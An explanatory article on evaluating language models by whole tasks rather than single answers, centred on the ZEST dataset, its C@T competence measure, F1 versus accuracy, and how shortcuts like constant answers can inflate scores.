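# Scoring a model on a whole task: many inputs for each task description

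## What it means to test a task rather than an answer

Whole-task evaluation tests whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can carry out a given instruction. A tester writes the instruction, for instance "Mark every post that offers a weapon for sale", runs the model on a batch of posts, and judges whether the answers, taken together, amount to doing the job. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, instead contain hundreds or thousands of separate questions and report the share a model gets right. That share measures how often the model answers correctly, but it is a weaker guide to whether the model can carry out any particular instruction, because a model can reach a right answer by a wrong route, and one right answer doesn't show which route it took.

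### Tasks, descriptions and decision functions

*Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller, Lourie and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a task as a set of allowed inputs, a set of allowed outputs, and a probability distribution over the two together. The distribution determines how often each input occurs and which output is right for it. If every input has exactly one right output, a rule linking inputs to outputs determines the right answers. How often each input occurs is then specified separately, and in practice it depends on which inputs the tester collects.

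A task description is a text that conveys the rule. It may be a question, a policy or a set of instructions, so long as it applies to any input of a certain kind. People who label data for machine learning work from such texts. They read the description, look at an input and write down the output. Developers have usually trained a model on the labelled examples and discarded the description. Weller and colleagues proposed giving the model the description instead and testing it on tasks for which it had seen no examples.

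*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) uses the notation M(I, x) = y, where the model M takes an instruction I (the task description) and an input x and returns an output y. When the description is fixed, the output depends only on the input. This mapping from inputs to outputs, f(x) = M(I, x), is the model's decision function for that description. A model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same input differently on two runs, so the tester has to switch the randomness off or average over runs. A pair is one description together with one input, scored as a single answer.

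A model's decision function is usually implicit in its answers, but occasionally the model writes it down. In *DCP-Bench-Open*, Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025) had models turn descriptions of scheduling, logistics and similar problems into programs that a solver could run. Each prompt contained one set of data. For 23 of the problems, the researchers also ran the same program on further sets of data that the model never saw. Programs by gpt-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, solved the visible data for 18 of the 23 problems (78.3%) and all the hidden data for 14 (60.9%). So at least four programs were wrong even though they solved the visible data. The researchers suspect that such programs had details of the visible data built in, such as the length of a list. Four programs is not many, but readers can see the function in the program itself instead of inferring it from answers.

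### Why one passage is not enough

Reading comprehension, where a system gets a passage and a question about it, is the oldest large-scale text setting with this problem. To build *SQuAD*, one of the best-known datasets, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid workers to read a Wikipedia paragraph, write up to five questions about it, and mark each answer in the text. For a paragraph on rain and snow, one question was "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer was "gravity".

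Several different functions would return "gravity" here and be marked correct. One finds the cause in the paragraph. Another ignores the paragraph and uses school physics. A third returns whatever noun follows "falls under", and a fourth returns "gravity" for any text. A second passage might distinguish them, but there isn't one, because the worker wrote the question for this paragraph and it has no sensible answer in a paragraph about, say, Martin Luther. Weller and colleagues observe that reading-comprehension questions "typically only make sense for a single input", which is why they hesitate to call such questions task descriptions.

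Models do take such shortcuts. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, gave models only the passage or only the question and found that they often did surprisingly well. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of artificial reading exercises, passage-only models got more than half the answers right. SQuAD looked better built by this measure, so a model may be using a good function even when the format cannot reveal which function it is using. More recently, *SCOP* (2025) reported that language models sometimes answer a question correctly but pick out the wrong sentences as support. GPT-4o did this over seven times as often on questions that required inference as on questions that only required finding the right sentence. A model could read well and still pick the wrong supporting sentences, so this doesn't prove that it reached the answer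 the wrong way, but it does make the right answer weaker evidence that the model read well.

Teachers use a handful of questions, not hundreds, to judge whether a pupil understands long division. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why this works for people. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels each use of the concept as valid (1) or invalid (0). An enormous number of such functions are possible in principle, but people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short exam is therefore enough if its questions rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have. The paper calls a smallest such set of questions a keystone set.

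The argument carries over to models only if they misunderstand in the same few ways as people do. To check, the researchers had seven models from 2024 and early 2025 define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then apply them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But when models judged whether examples fit a concept they had defined correctly, they got a little over a quarter wrong, where random guessing would get half wrong. The researchers argue that a good definition is strong evidence that a person can recognise a case, but it was much weaker evidence for these models. Their claim about people rests on examples of errors that no one who understood the concept would make, rather than on a measured human error rate, and the models are now old. Neither limitation affects the logical point that the number of answers a tester needs depends on how many wrong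 functions are plausible. Nobody has a list of those functions for a model.

### A worked example

Some questions make sense for many passages. Weller and colleagues built the ZEST dataset from such questions, with about twenty passages for each. One of the questions is "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" The right output is "Yes" for a passage inviting visitors to see the four major waterfalls at Whiskeytown, and "not answerable" for passages that don't settle the question.

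Suppose a tester has 20 passages for this question, and the correct answer is "Yes" for 8 of them and "not answerable" for the other 12. A model answers "Yes" whenever the word "waterfall" appears and "not answerable" otherwise. All 8 "Yes" passages contain the word, so the model gets them right. It also gets 7 of the other 12 right, because they never mention a waterfall. The remaining 5 mention one but don't say that anyone can hike to it, perhaps because the falls are visible from the road or the trail has closed. The model wrongly answers "Yes" to all 5.

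That makes 15 correct answers out of 20. A tester who draws one passage at random has a 75% chance of seeing a correct answer, but one who follows the usual reading-comprehension practice and picks a passage that contains the answer will always see one. Two possible outputs and 20 passages allow 2²⁰ different decision functions, a little over a million, and one correct answer eliminates exactly half of them.

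A second model does even less. It answers "not answerable" to everything, and it is right on 12 passages of 20, or 60%. Plain accuracy thus puts a model that never reads the passage only 15 points behind one that at least looks for a relevant word. Where one output is much more common than the others, testers often turn to a different measure, F1, and it needs two preliminary definitions. Treat "not answerable" as the negative class, meaning the output that counts as finding nothing, and "Yes" as the positive one. Precision is the share of the model's "Yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the passages calling for "Yes" on which the model answers "Yes". F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

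F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so high recall alone cannot produce a high F1. The word-matching model answers "Yes" 13 times and is right 8 times, so its precision is 8/13, or about 0.62. It misses none of the 8 inputs whose correct answer is "Yes", so its recall is 1 and its F1 is 16/21, or about 0.76. The model that always answers "not answerable" finds none of the 8, so its recall is 0. Its precision is undefined (0/0), and its F1 is 0 by convention.

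| Decision function | Right answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if the word "waterfall" appears | 15 of 20 (75%) | 0.62 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Always "not answerable" | 12 of 20 (60%) | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Always "Yes" | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0.40 | 1 | 0.57 |

The last row shows a weakness of F1. A model that answers "Yes" to everything is right less often than one that answers "not answerable" to everything, yet its F1 is 0.57 and the other model's is 0, because the formula doesn't include correct "not answerable" answers. Leaving them out can also help. If we add 20 more passages that never mention a waterfall, the word-matching model's accuracy rises from 75% to 87.5% even though its rule is no better, while its F1 stays at 0.76.

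Weller and colleagues chose F1 because their own data had this imbalance, with 62% of the test answers being "not answerable". As a check, they trained a model on the passages with the questions removed. It answered "not answerable" every time on the development set, which was correct for 67% of the pairs, but its mean F1 was only 1 out of 100. That point came from one task with no positive answers, because the scoring rule counts such a task as done when a model finds none.

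### Averaging over pairs and averaging over tasks

A tester with many tasks has to combine the results into one number. Averaging over pairs means taking the share of all answers that are correct, which is called average accuracy. Averaging over tasks means scoring each task first and then taking the mean of those scores.

If every task has the same number of inputs and the score within a task is accuracy, the average over pairs equals the average over tasks. The two can differ when task sizes differ. If the word-matching model gets 15 out of 20 right on the waterfall question and 76 out of 80 on another question, it scores 91% over pairs but 85% over tasks, the mean of 75% and 95%, because the smaller task carries as much weight as the larger one. Even with equal sizes, the averages can differ when the score within a task is something other than accuracy. F1 is a ratio, and the F1 of the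 pooled pairs is not generally the mean of the tasks' separate F1s. A pass mark, below which a task earns nothing, can also make the averages differ.

How much this matters in practice varies. MMLU, a widely used exam, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. These subjects are looser than tasks as defined above, because each question has its own wording and no single description covers all the questions in a subject. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) recommend averaging over the subjects because that better reflects their diversity, but they note that the choice generally makes little difference. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian models under two schemes, and 12 of the 15 pairwise comparisons reversed between them. One scheme averaged over tasks and the other over categories of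 task, but the schemes also differed in how they posed the questions, measured success and rescaled the scores, so the reversals can't all be attributed to the averaging.

Neither average is a good measure of how evenly a model performs across tasks. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has the same mean as a model with 50% on both. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of 23 reasoning tasks, uses a harmonic mean across tasks for this reason. With the plain version of that formula, the uneven model scores 18% and the even one still scores 50%.

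People agree on this arithmetic but disagree about what a tester should do with it, and three views are common. One is that a model should get credit only for whole tasks, as in Weller and colleagues' measure C@T, the share of tasks on which a model reaches a pass mark of T per cent. Another is that average accuracy over pairs is enough, since it estimates how often the model will be right on further pairs drawn in the same way. The third is that the choice of inputs matters more than their number. Only the 5 passages with a waterfall and no hike distinguish word-matching from the correct rule, so on this view a tester should look for more passages like those. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) produces such inputs by making small edits to existing test items, usually changing the right answer.

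## The case for crediting only whole tasks

Someone planning a camping trip might want the name and location of every campground mentioned in a pile of web pages. Nobody has labelled examples for this job or will make any, because the camper needs it done only once. Weller and colleagues use this example to show what they hope to make possible, which is for a person to build a small tool for filtering, sorting or extracting text just by describing what it should return. The camper will use one description on many pages, and needs to know whether to trust the model with all of them.

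On this view, a tester should score the model on all the inputs of a task, decide whether that score is good enough to count as doing the task, and then average over tasks. The model gets no credit for a task on which it falls short.

Giving no credit for a partly done job may seem harsh, because a half-working tool still has some value. The word-matching model in the waterfall example answers "Yes" for 13 of the 20 passages, and 5 of those answers are wrong. A hiker who gets that list has to check all 13 but doesn't have to read the other 7. A supporter of whole-task credit can reply that the hiker doesn't know the 7 are safe to skip. They are safe only because this model happens to miss no real waterfall hikes, and the hiker could learn that only by testing the model on this question. The reply is good when checking the answers takes as much work as doing the task, but weaker when people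 only want a rough first sift.

### The formula

Suppose a dataset has M tasks. For each task j the tester chooses a score μⱼ, such as accuracy or F1, and a pass mark cⱼ. Weller and colleagues define the model's competence as

competence = (1/M) × Σⱼ 1(μⱼ ≥ cⱼ)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum counts the tasks the model passes, and dividing by M turns the count into a share. If every task has the same pass mark T, the result is C@T. There are two percentages here, and they are easy to confuse. If the score within a task is accuracy, a C@90 of 72% means that the model gets at least 90% of the inputs right on 72% of the tasks.

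The word-matching model has an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 76 on the waterfall question (F1 scores from here on run from 0 to 100). By either measure, it reaches the threshold of 75 but not the threshold of 90. The question therefore adds one task to the model's count for C@75 and none for C@90.

A pass mark of 90 is stricter with F1 than with accuracy. Accuracy allows two mistakes in 20. With 8 passages calling for "Yes", F1 allows only one. A single false "Yes" gives 16/17, or 94, and a single missed "Yes" gives 14/15, or 93, but any two mistakes bring the score below 90. The result still depends on which passages the tester has. If only one of the 20 had mentioned a waterfall without a hike, word-matching would have passed at 90 too. Those who care more about the choice of inputs start from this dependence.

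The formula lets the pass mark vary from task to task. A camper might accept a pass mark of 75, while a company removing weapon sales from its site might want a much higher one. Weller and colleagues applied the same marks to every ZEST task and reported C@75 and C@90.

### How ZEST was built

Weller and colleagues got ZEST's questions from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers wrote questions that someone might ask about any US president, any dog breed or any US national park. After the researchers removed questions with duplicate meanings, about 100 were left for each of the three domains.

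These workers wrote their questions before anyone had collected passages, so unlike SQuAD's workers, they couldn't copy a passage's wording or build a question around an answer they had already seen. As a result, many of the passages found later don't answer the question, which is why "not answerable" is so often the right output.

To find passages, the researchers used the words of each question as a search query on Google and Bing. They searched only Wikipedia and the White House site for presidents, Wikipedia's 524 dog-breed pages for breeds, and the national parks' website for parks. They took the text around each search result, about 120 words on average, and let no president, breed or park supply more than 5% of the passages. This method probably makes the unanswerable passages harder than random ones. A search for waterfall hikes tends to return pages that mention waterfalls or hikes,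 so a model can't reject a passage merely for being off topic.

Three workers then answered each question for each passage. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers took the majority answer. When workers had to extract text, they preferred the shorter answer if the others contained it. The finished dataset has 25,026 pairs for 1,251 tasks, or 20 passages per task. Annotation cost about $9,000, which is 36 cents a pair and a little over $7 a task.

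Only about 300 of the 1,251 tasks are original, or base, questions. Other workers made the rest by altering a base question in one of four ways.

| Type of question | What the worker did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Wrote a question for any park, breed or president | "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" |
| Paraphrase | Changed the wording and kept the meaning | "Is there a waterfall to hike to at this national park?" |
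| Semantic flip | Changed the meaning with as small an edit as possible | "Can I hike to a canyon at this national park?" |
| Composition | Combined two base questions into one | A question about the best season for seeing a park's popular waterfalls |
| Output structure | Asked for a list with several labelled fields | A list of waterfall hikes, with wheelchair access for each |

Each alteration tests something different about how a model uses the description. A paraphrase requires the same decision function as its base question and comes with the same passages, so any change in the answers is due to wording alone. A flip looks almost the same as the base question but requires a different function. Contrast sets make the same kind of small edit to the input and usually don't change the question.

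The researchers put 599 tasks in the test set, 538 in the training set and 114 in the development set, which developers use for tuning. They kept every altered question in the same set as its base question. Otherwise, a model could have trained on the waterfall question and then been tested on a paraphrase of it.

### Partial credit and the double requirement

About half of ZEST's tasks ask for something other than "Yes" or "No", and an extracted answer can be partly right. One question asks what kinds of trout live in a park. For one passage the model answered "Brown trout", and the reference answer was brown trout and brook trout. Plain F1 would have to call this either right or wrong. Weller and colleagues instead give each answer an overlap score sᵢ between 0 and 1, based on the words it shares with the reference answer, and put the sum of those scores where the count of right answers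 would normally stand:

precision = Σ sᵢ / m⁺ and recall = Σ sᵢ / g⁺

Here m⁺ is the number of passages for which the model gives an answer other than "not answerable", and g⁺ is the number for which it should give one. Suppose 8 of the 20 passages name some trout, the model gives answers for exactly those 8, and a half-complete list earns 0.5. With seven full answers and one half answer, precision and recall are both 7.5/8, so F1 is 94 and the model passes at 90. With two half answers, F1 falls to 87.5 and the model fails, because partial credit applies to single answers and not to the task as a whole.

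For a structured list, the scoring program matches the model's entries to the reference entries and then compares them field by field. A model gets no credit for writing the field name "wheelchair accessible", because the question supplied it, but loses credit for getting the name wrong.

A model gets credit for a paraphrased or flipped question only if it also passes the base question. A model might ignore what the hike leads to and answer "Yes" whenever a passage describes a trail. If the canyon passages happen to suit this rule, the model would pass the canyon question by luck, but it is less likely to be lucky on the waterfall passages too. Weller and colleagues adopted the condition to avoid rewarding "artificially simple decision boundaries that only accidentally solve the task". They took the idea from Gardner and colleagues' consistency measure, which gives credit for a group of related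 items only if every item is right, and applied it to pairs of tasks.

### What the models of 2020 scored

The best model Weller and colleagues tested was T5-11B, a Google text model with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on ZEST's training tasks and four other question-answering datasets, then tested it on questions it had not seen. Its mean F1 was 56, its C@75 was 28 and its C@90 was 12. Leaving out the other four datasets made almost no difference (55, 28 and 11). BART-large, which has 406 million parameters, scored 38, 11 and 4. One of the researchers answered 55 of the test tasks and scored 74, 61 and 42.

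All these models are far weaker than today's, but the difference between the measures is still of interest. T5 reached three-quarters of the human score by mean F1 but less than a third by C@90. A supporter of whole-task credit will say that mean F1 obscured how seldom the model could complete a whole task. A defender of average accuracy can answer that a pass mark exaggerates differences between scores on either side of it.

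The paper describes the mean as ignoring the grouping into tasks, but it looks like an average of each task's F1 score. The model trained without questions got its one point from a single task, which could happen in that way only if the mean were taken over tasks.

| Type of question | T5-11B: mean F1 | C@75 | C@90 | Person: mean F1 | C@75 | C@90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 43 | 22 | 88 | 85 | 54 |
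| Paraphrase | 56 | 32 | 16 | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| Composition | 65 | 41 | 15 | 79 | 67 | 44 |
| Semantic flip | 47 | 18 | 5 | 68 | 50 | 40 |
| Output structure | 47 | 10 | 3 | 51 | 30 | 20 |
| All | 56 | 28 | 12 | 74 | 61 | 42 |

T5's C@90 is about 22% on base questions and about 5% on flips, but the flip row is stricter because a model has to pass two tasks to get credit for one. The 5% is therefore not the rate at which T5 can handle a flipped question by itself. If flips were exactly as hard as base questions, and passing one had no bearing on passing the other, T5 would pass both in 0.22 × 0.22 of cases, or about 5%, which is the reported figure. The same calculation for C@75 gives 0.43 × 0.43, or 18%, which also matches. So the double requirement could account for the whole drop. Flips were in fact harder, but the evidence for this is the mean F1, which fell from 63 to 47 and isn't subject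 to the double requirement.

The results for paraphrases are different. With a pass mark of 90, T5 would pass both a question and its paraphrase about 5% of the time if the two outcomes were unrelated. It passed both 16% of the time. If the paraphrased questions were typical of base questions, T5 passed the paraphrase in nearly three-quarters of the cases where it passed the original. This is some evidence that T5 was carrying out the same function under both wordings, as it should, but in about a quarter of those cases rewording the question took it below the mark.

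The composition and output-structure rows have no double requirement, so one can compare them directly with the base row. Composition had almost no effect on the mean. Output structure cut C@90 from 22 to 3. The required data format, JSON, caused little of this drop, since only 1.5% of T5's answers to these questions failed to parse. A task with several fields per entry gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and the person also did badly on these tasks.

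The human scores are a rough guide. They come from one person, who had helped design the dataset, and the 55 tasks are spread over five types, or about eleven each, so a single task can move a row by nine points. The base row is odd because the person had a mean F1 of 88 but failed nearly half the tasks when the pass mark was 90. The person may have made mistakes, or the reference answers may have been wrong or debatable. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Either way, a model could score above 42 without understanding the questions better than a person does.

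Weller and colleagues also sorted 100 of the model's errors by kind. In 37, the model gave an answer when the passage supported none, and in 30 it answered "not answerable" when there was an answer. One question was whether a park's volcanoes are dormant. The passage only defines the words "dormant" and "extinct", but the model answered "Yes". This looks like word-matching, as in the waterfall example, though one answer can't prove it.

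### Passing a task without reading the passage

The strongest argument for whole-task credit is that a model is very unlikely to pass by luck or by a crude rule when it must be right on nearly all of 20 passages. A result from ZEST weakens this argument. The researchers trained one version of T5 on the questions alone, without the passages, and scored it on the development set.

| What T5-11B saw | Mean F1 | C@75 | C@90 |
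|---|---|---|---|
| Question and passage | 56 | 32 | 12 |
| Question only | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Passage only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Weller and colleagues conclude from these numbers that a model needs both the question and the passage to perform well. That is clearly right by mean F1, but much less clear at a pass mark of 90. A model that was never given a passage got credit for 7% of the tasks (about 8 of 114), and the full model got credit for 12% (about 14).

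Unexpectedly, a higher pass mark made the test worse at excluding a model that can't see the input. The question-only model had about a fifth of the full model's mean F1, a third of its C@75 and more than half of its C@90.

The likely reason is that answers are skewed within some tasks. Without the passage, all 20 pairs of a task look identical to the model, so it gives the same answer 20 times. Its decision function is a constant. If k of the 20 passages call for "Yes" and the rest for "not answerable", a model that always answers "Yes" has a precision of k/20 and a recall of 1, which gives

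F1 = 2k / (20 + k)

For the waterfall question k is 8, and the constant answer earns 57. At k = 12 it earns exactly 75, which is enough to pass an only slightly lopsided task at the lower mark. At k = 17 it earns 92 and passes at 90. A model can predict which questions are lopsided without seeing the test passages, because it has trained on hundreds of similar questions and has learned some facts about the world. For example, it would score well by answering "Yes" every time it was asked whether a president was married.

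A model could also get credit for a task by always answering "not answerable", but this works only on the one development task with no positive answers, so it explains at most one of the eight.

The question-only scores fit this account. The 10% of tasks that the model passed at 75, most of which it also passed at 90, must have contributed at least 8.5 of its 12 points of mean F1. On the remaining 90% of tasks, it averaged about 4 or less. One would expect constant answers to produce this pattern of nearly perfect scores on a few tasks and very low scores on the rest. The account is still a reconstruction, because the paper gives the share of "not answerable" only for the whole dataset.

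This doesn't mean the full model ignored the passages. If it passed 14 tasks and the question-only model passed 8, at least 6 of the 14 were tasks the question-only model failed. The other 8 are in doubt because, on a lopsided task, a careful reader and a model that always answers "Yes" can get the same score, and both get credit under C@90.

Benchmarks that combine text with images or video have the same weakness. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in video. Its questions come from templates, and a template applied to many videos is close to a task description with many inputs. The answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, a similar test with still images, books are the nearer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them.

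Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates but about other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video on and by 18.8 points with the video off, so most of the improvement may have come from better guessing rather than better vision. T5's question-only version had a similar advantage, since it had trained on ZEST questions of the same kinds as those in the test.

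Besides exploiting skewed answers, models can do well without the input by using what they already know. On the medical image questions in *MedQA-MM* (2026), a panel of open models averaged 54.0% from the text alone and 62.6% with the image. Each question has its own wording and answer options, from which a model that knows medicine can often work out the most likely answer. Brown and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o, which answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in the image exam MMMU correctly without seeing the images. Training a text-only model on most of the exam's questions barely helped it with the rest, so they attributed GPT-4o's score mainly to what it already knew.

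A tester can easily correct for skewed answers by working out from the reference answers alone what the best constant answer would score on each task, then removing the tasks where it would pass. Brown and colleagues did something similar to VSI-Bench, removing 54% of the questions based on answer statistics. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video. The gap between the two scores therefore grew from 12.4 points to 16.7, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4.

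Someone who favours whole-task credit can accept this amendment without giving up the principle. A model would then earn credit only for tasks that no constant answer can pass. However, some real jobs are lopsided enough for a constant answer to pass, and the tester would have to discard them. The amendment also doesn't deal with rules that look at the input, such as word-matching, which passes the waterfall question at 75, where the best constant answer gets only 57.

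### Later results, and the lack of recent ones

Weller and colleagues scored whole tasks, but they trained T5 on single pairs mixed together from all the training tasks and chose which version to test by its accuracy on individual pairs. Ye and Ren (2021), in *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*, argued that a model trained this way learns to solve examples instead of tasks. Their method, Hypter, makes the step from description to function explicit. A second network reads a task description and produces adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters inserted into a large model. Every input of that task then goes through the same adapted model.

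Hypter is trained in two stages. In the first, the main model learns from pairs in the ordinary way. In the second, the researchers freeze the main model and draw one training task at a time. The second network produces adapters from the task's description, and the researchers use the errors on a batch of that task's examples to improve this network. They still minimise an error over individual examples, with no pass mark, so Hypter trains on one task at a time without directly aiming at C@T.

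The gains were small. On the test set, Hypter raised BART-large's C@90 from 3.98 to 4.43, which Ye and Ren report as an 11.3% relative improvement. That is about three more tasks out of 599. With the smaller BART-base, C@90 rose from 2.23 to 2.53, but C@75 fell from 7.03 to 6.72. Over seven training runs on the development set, BART-large's average C@90 rose from 7.17 to 7.62. This gain was statistically significant in a paired comparison of the runs, though scores varied between runs by much more than the gain. The gain disappeared when they trained on half the tasks, or on half the examples for each task. T5-11B, which has about 27 times as many parameters as BART-large and used no adapters, had a C@90 of 12, so a larger model helped far more than a better way of reading the description.

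Datasets with many inputs per task were so scarce that Ye and Ren made their second one by regrouping SQuAD's questions. They sorted the questions by a two-word phrase containing the question word, such as "what country" or "when does", and treated that phrase as the task description. The phrase alone was not enough to answer from a passage, so the input had to include the full question. They scored this dataset by mean F1 and set no pass mark.

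ZEST then fell out of use. The public leaderboard that Weller and colleagues set up has four entries, three from their own paper and one for Hypter, and the newest is from December 2020. Nobody appears to have published ZEST scores for a model released in 2025 or 2026. A new score would need to be interpreted carefully, because the questions and passages have been public for six years and a recent model may have trained on them.

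Researchers still use the idea behind Hypter but have dropped the way it was scored. Text-to-LoRA, a 2025 system from Sakana AI, also turns a task description into a small set of extra parameters for a language model. According to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*, the system's best version averaged 67.7% over ten standard benchmarks. That average doesn't show how many of the ten the model did well enough on to be useful.

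There is newer evidence on whether models can get a function from a description, but it comes from arithmetic. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, define a task much as Weller and colleagues do. In their experiments, an input is a short list of numbers, the output is a weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise, and the description gives approximate values for the hidden weights. They measure a description's value by how many worked examples would reduce a model's error by the same amount.

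For an ideal predictor, a description that gives each of five weights to within about 0.1 is worth about 106 examples. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the description belongs to some other task, it is worth only about 5 before the predictor has seen any examples, because the predictor can't yet tell whether to trust it. Whole-task tests such as ZEST assume that the description is the right one.

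Nguyen and colleagues found that language models made far too little use of precise descriptions when they had to answer at once. When the models could reason before answering, most came close to the ideal predictor's error. A current model may therefore carry out a described function well with reasoning and poorly without it, so a tester who reports C@T should state whether reasoning was on. These experiments measured average squared error and set no pass mark, and a weighted sum is much harder to misread than a question about waterfalls.

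## The case for average accuracy, and what a whole-task score adds to it

C@90 gives a model no credit for a task on which it gets 17 of 20 inputs right. Suppose the score within each task is accuracy, and a developer improves a model from 12 right answers per task to 17. Average accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, while C@90 stays at 0%. One more right answer per task raises average accuracy by only five points but takes C@90 from 0% to 100%. A developer who tracked only C@90 would see no progress for a long time and then an apparent breakthrough.

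Average accuracy counts every answer equally, so each additional correct answer raises the score by the same amount, whichever task it belongs to. Nobody has to choose a pass mark. A user can also work out from the average how many mistakes to expect. If a company pays a clerk to correct each wrong answer, the bill depends on the number of mistakes, not on which tasks they come from.

A stronger defence of average accuracy, that it already determines the whole-task score, has partial support. If models with a higher average always had a higher C@90, the two measures would rank models identically, and C@90 would only change the spacing between their scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models' accuracy with how often they keep the same answer when a question is reworded. Among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, the more accurate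 ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, since a weak model can consistently repeat a wrong answer. But this consistency doesn't measure whether a model gets every version right, and a correlation of 0.79 leaves room for exceptions.

### What an average of 80% allows

Take a test with 20 inputs per task and a pass mark of 18 right answers, and a model whose average accuracy is 80%, or 16 right answers per task. To work out its C@90 from this, we need an assumption about where the errors fall. The simplest is that every answer in every task has an 80% chance of being right, whatever happens on the others. The chance of at least 18 right answers in a task is then

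190 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8²⁰ = 0.137 + 0.058 + 0.012 ≈ 0.21

The three terms are the chances of exactly 18, 19 and 20 right answers. There are 190 ways to choose two wrong answers out of 20, and 20 ways to choose one. On this assumption C@90 is about 21%, but other arrangements of the same number of errors give very different values.

| How the right answers fall | Average accuracy | C@90 |
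|---|---|---|
| Exactly 16 right in every task | 80% | 0% |
| Independent errors at the same rate in every task | 80% | about 21% |
| All 20 right in 80% of tasks, none in the rest | 80% | 80% |
| 18 right in eight-ninths of tasks, none in the rest | 80% | about 89% |

The last row shows the highest possible C@90. A task needs 18 right answers to pass, and the model averages 16 per task, so it can pass at most 16/18 of the tasks. The first row would occur if every task had 16 easy inputs and 4 that were too hard for the model. The waterfall question is close to this, since word-matching gets 15 of its passages right and 5 wrong.

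All the models in this table have the same average, so they differ in C@90 only because their errors cluster differently by task. This clustering is called within-task correlation, the degree to which answers to inputs of the same task tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when each task's answers are all right or all wrong. It is slightly negative when every task has exactly 16 right answers, because each error then makes another error in the same task less likely.

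Even moderate clustering of errors can raise C@90 substantially. A model that is right 95% of the time on half of the tasks and 65% of the time on the other half averages 80%. If errors are independent within each task, its C@90 is about 47%, more than double that of a model that is right 80% of the time on every task.

How much freedom the average leaves depends on its level.

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible C@90 | Independent errors, equal rates | Highest possible C@90 |
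|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0.4% | 67% |
| 70% | 0% | 4% | 78% |
| 80% | 0% | 21% | 89% |
| 90% | 33% | 68% | 100% |
| 95% | 67% | 92% | 100% |

A tester therefore can't calculate C@90 from average accuracy without knowing how the errors are distributed across tasks. But C@90 is a rather crude measure of that distribution. The model with the highest C@90 in the first table gets 18 of 20 right on the tasks it passes, so its errors are less clustered than those of the all-or-nothing model that scores 80%. At an average of 99%, clustering lowers the score. Independent errors give a C@90 of 99.9%, because few tasks get the three errors needed to fail, while an all-or-nothing model gets 99%. A defender of the average could reasonably propose publishing it with the number of tasks at each score from 0 to 20, which would let readers calculate C@90 or apply any other pass mark.

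The ZEST results show that clustering doesn't have to come from skill. A task with an F1 of 90 or more contributes at least 90 points to the total, so the mean F1 limits how many such tasks there can be. Weller and colleagues reported a development-set mean for the full T5 model that allowed at most 62% of tasks to reach 90, and 12% did. For the version that saw only the questions, without the passages, the limit was 13%, and 7% of tasks reached 90. That version came much closer to its limit, probably by giving constant answers.

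### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Scores that stay flat and then jump also appear in a dispute about whether larger models suddenly gain new abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One well-known example is adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to figures quoted in a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

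Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such leaps come from the choice of metric. Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Suppose a right answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

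accuracy ≈ pᴸ

With five tokens, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 takes accuracy from 3% to 17% and then to 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens, L × (1 − p), falls in equal steps from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The same improvement therefore looks sudden when measured by accuracy but gradual when measured by the number of wrong tokens. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge in a footnote that tokens aren't independent, but they treat them as independent as an approximation.

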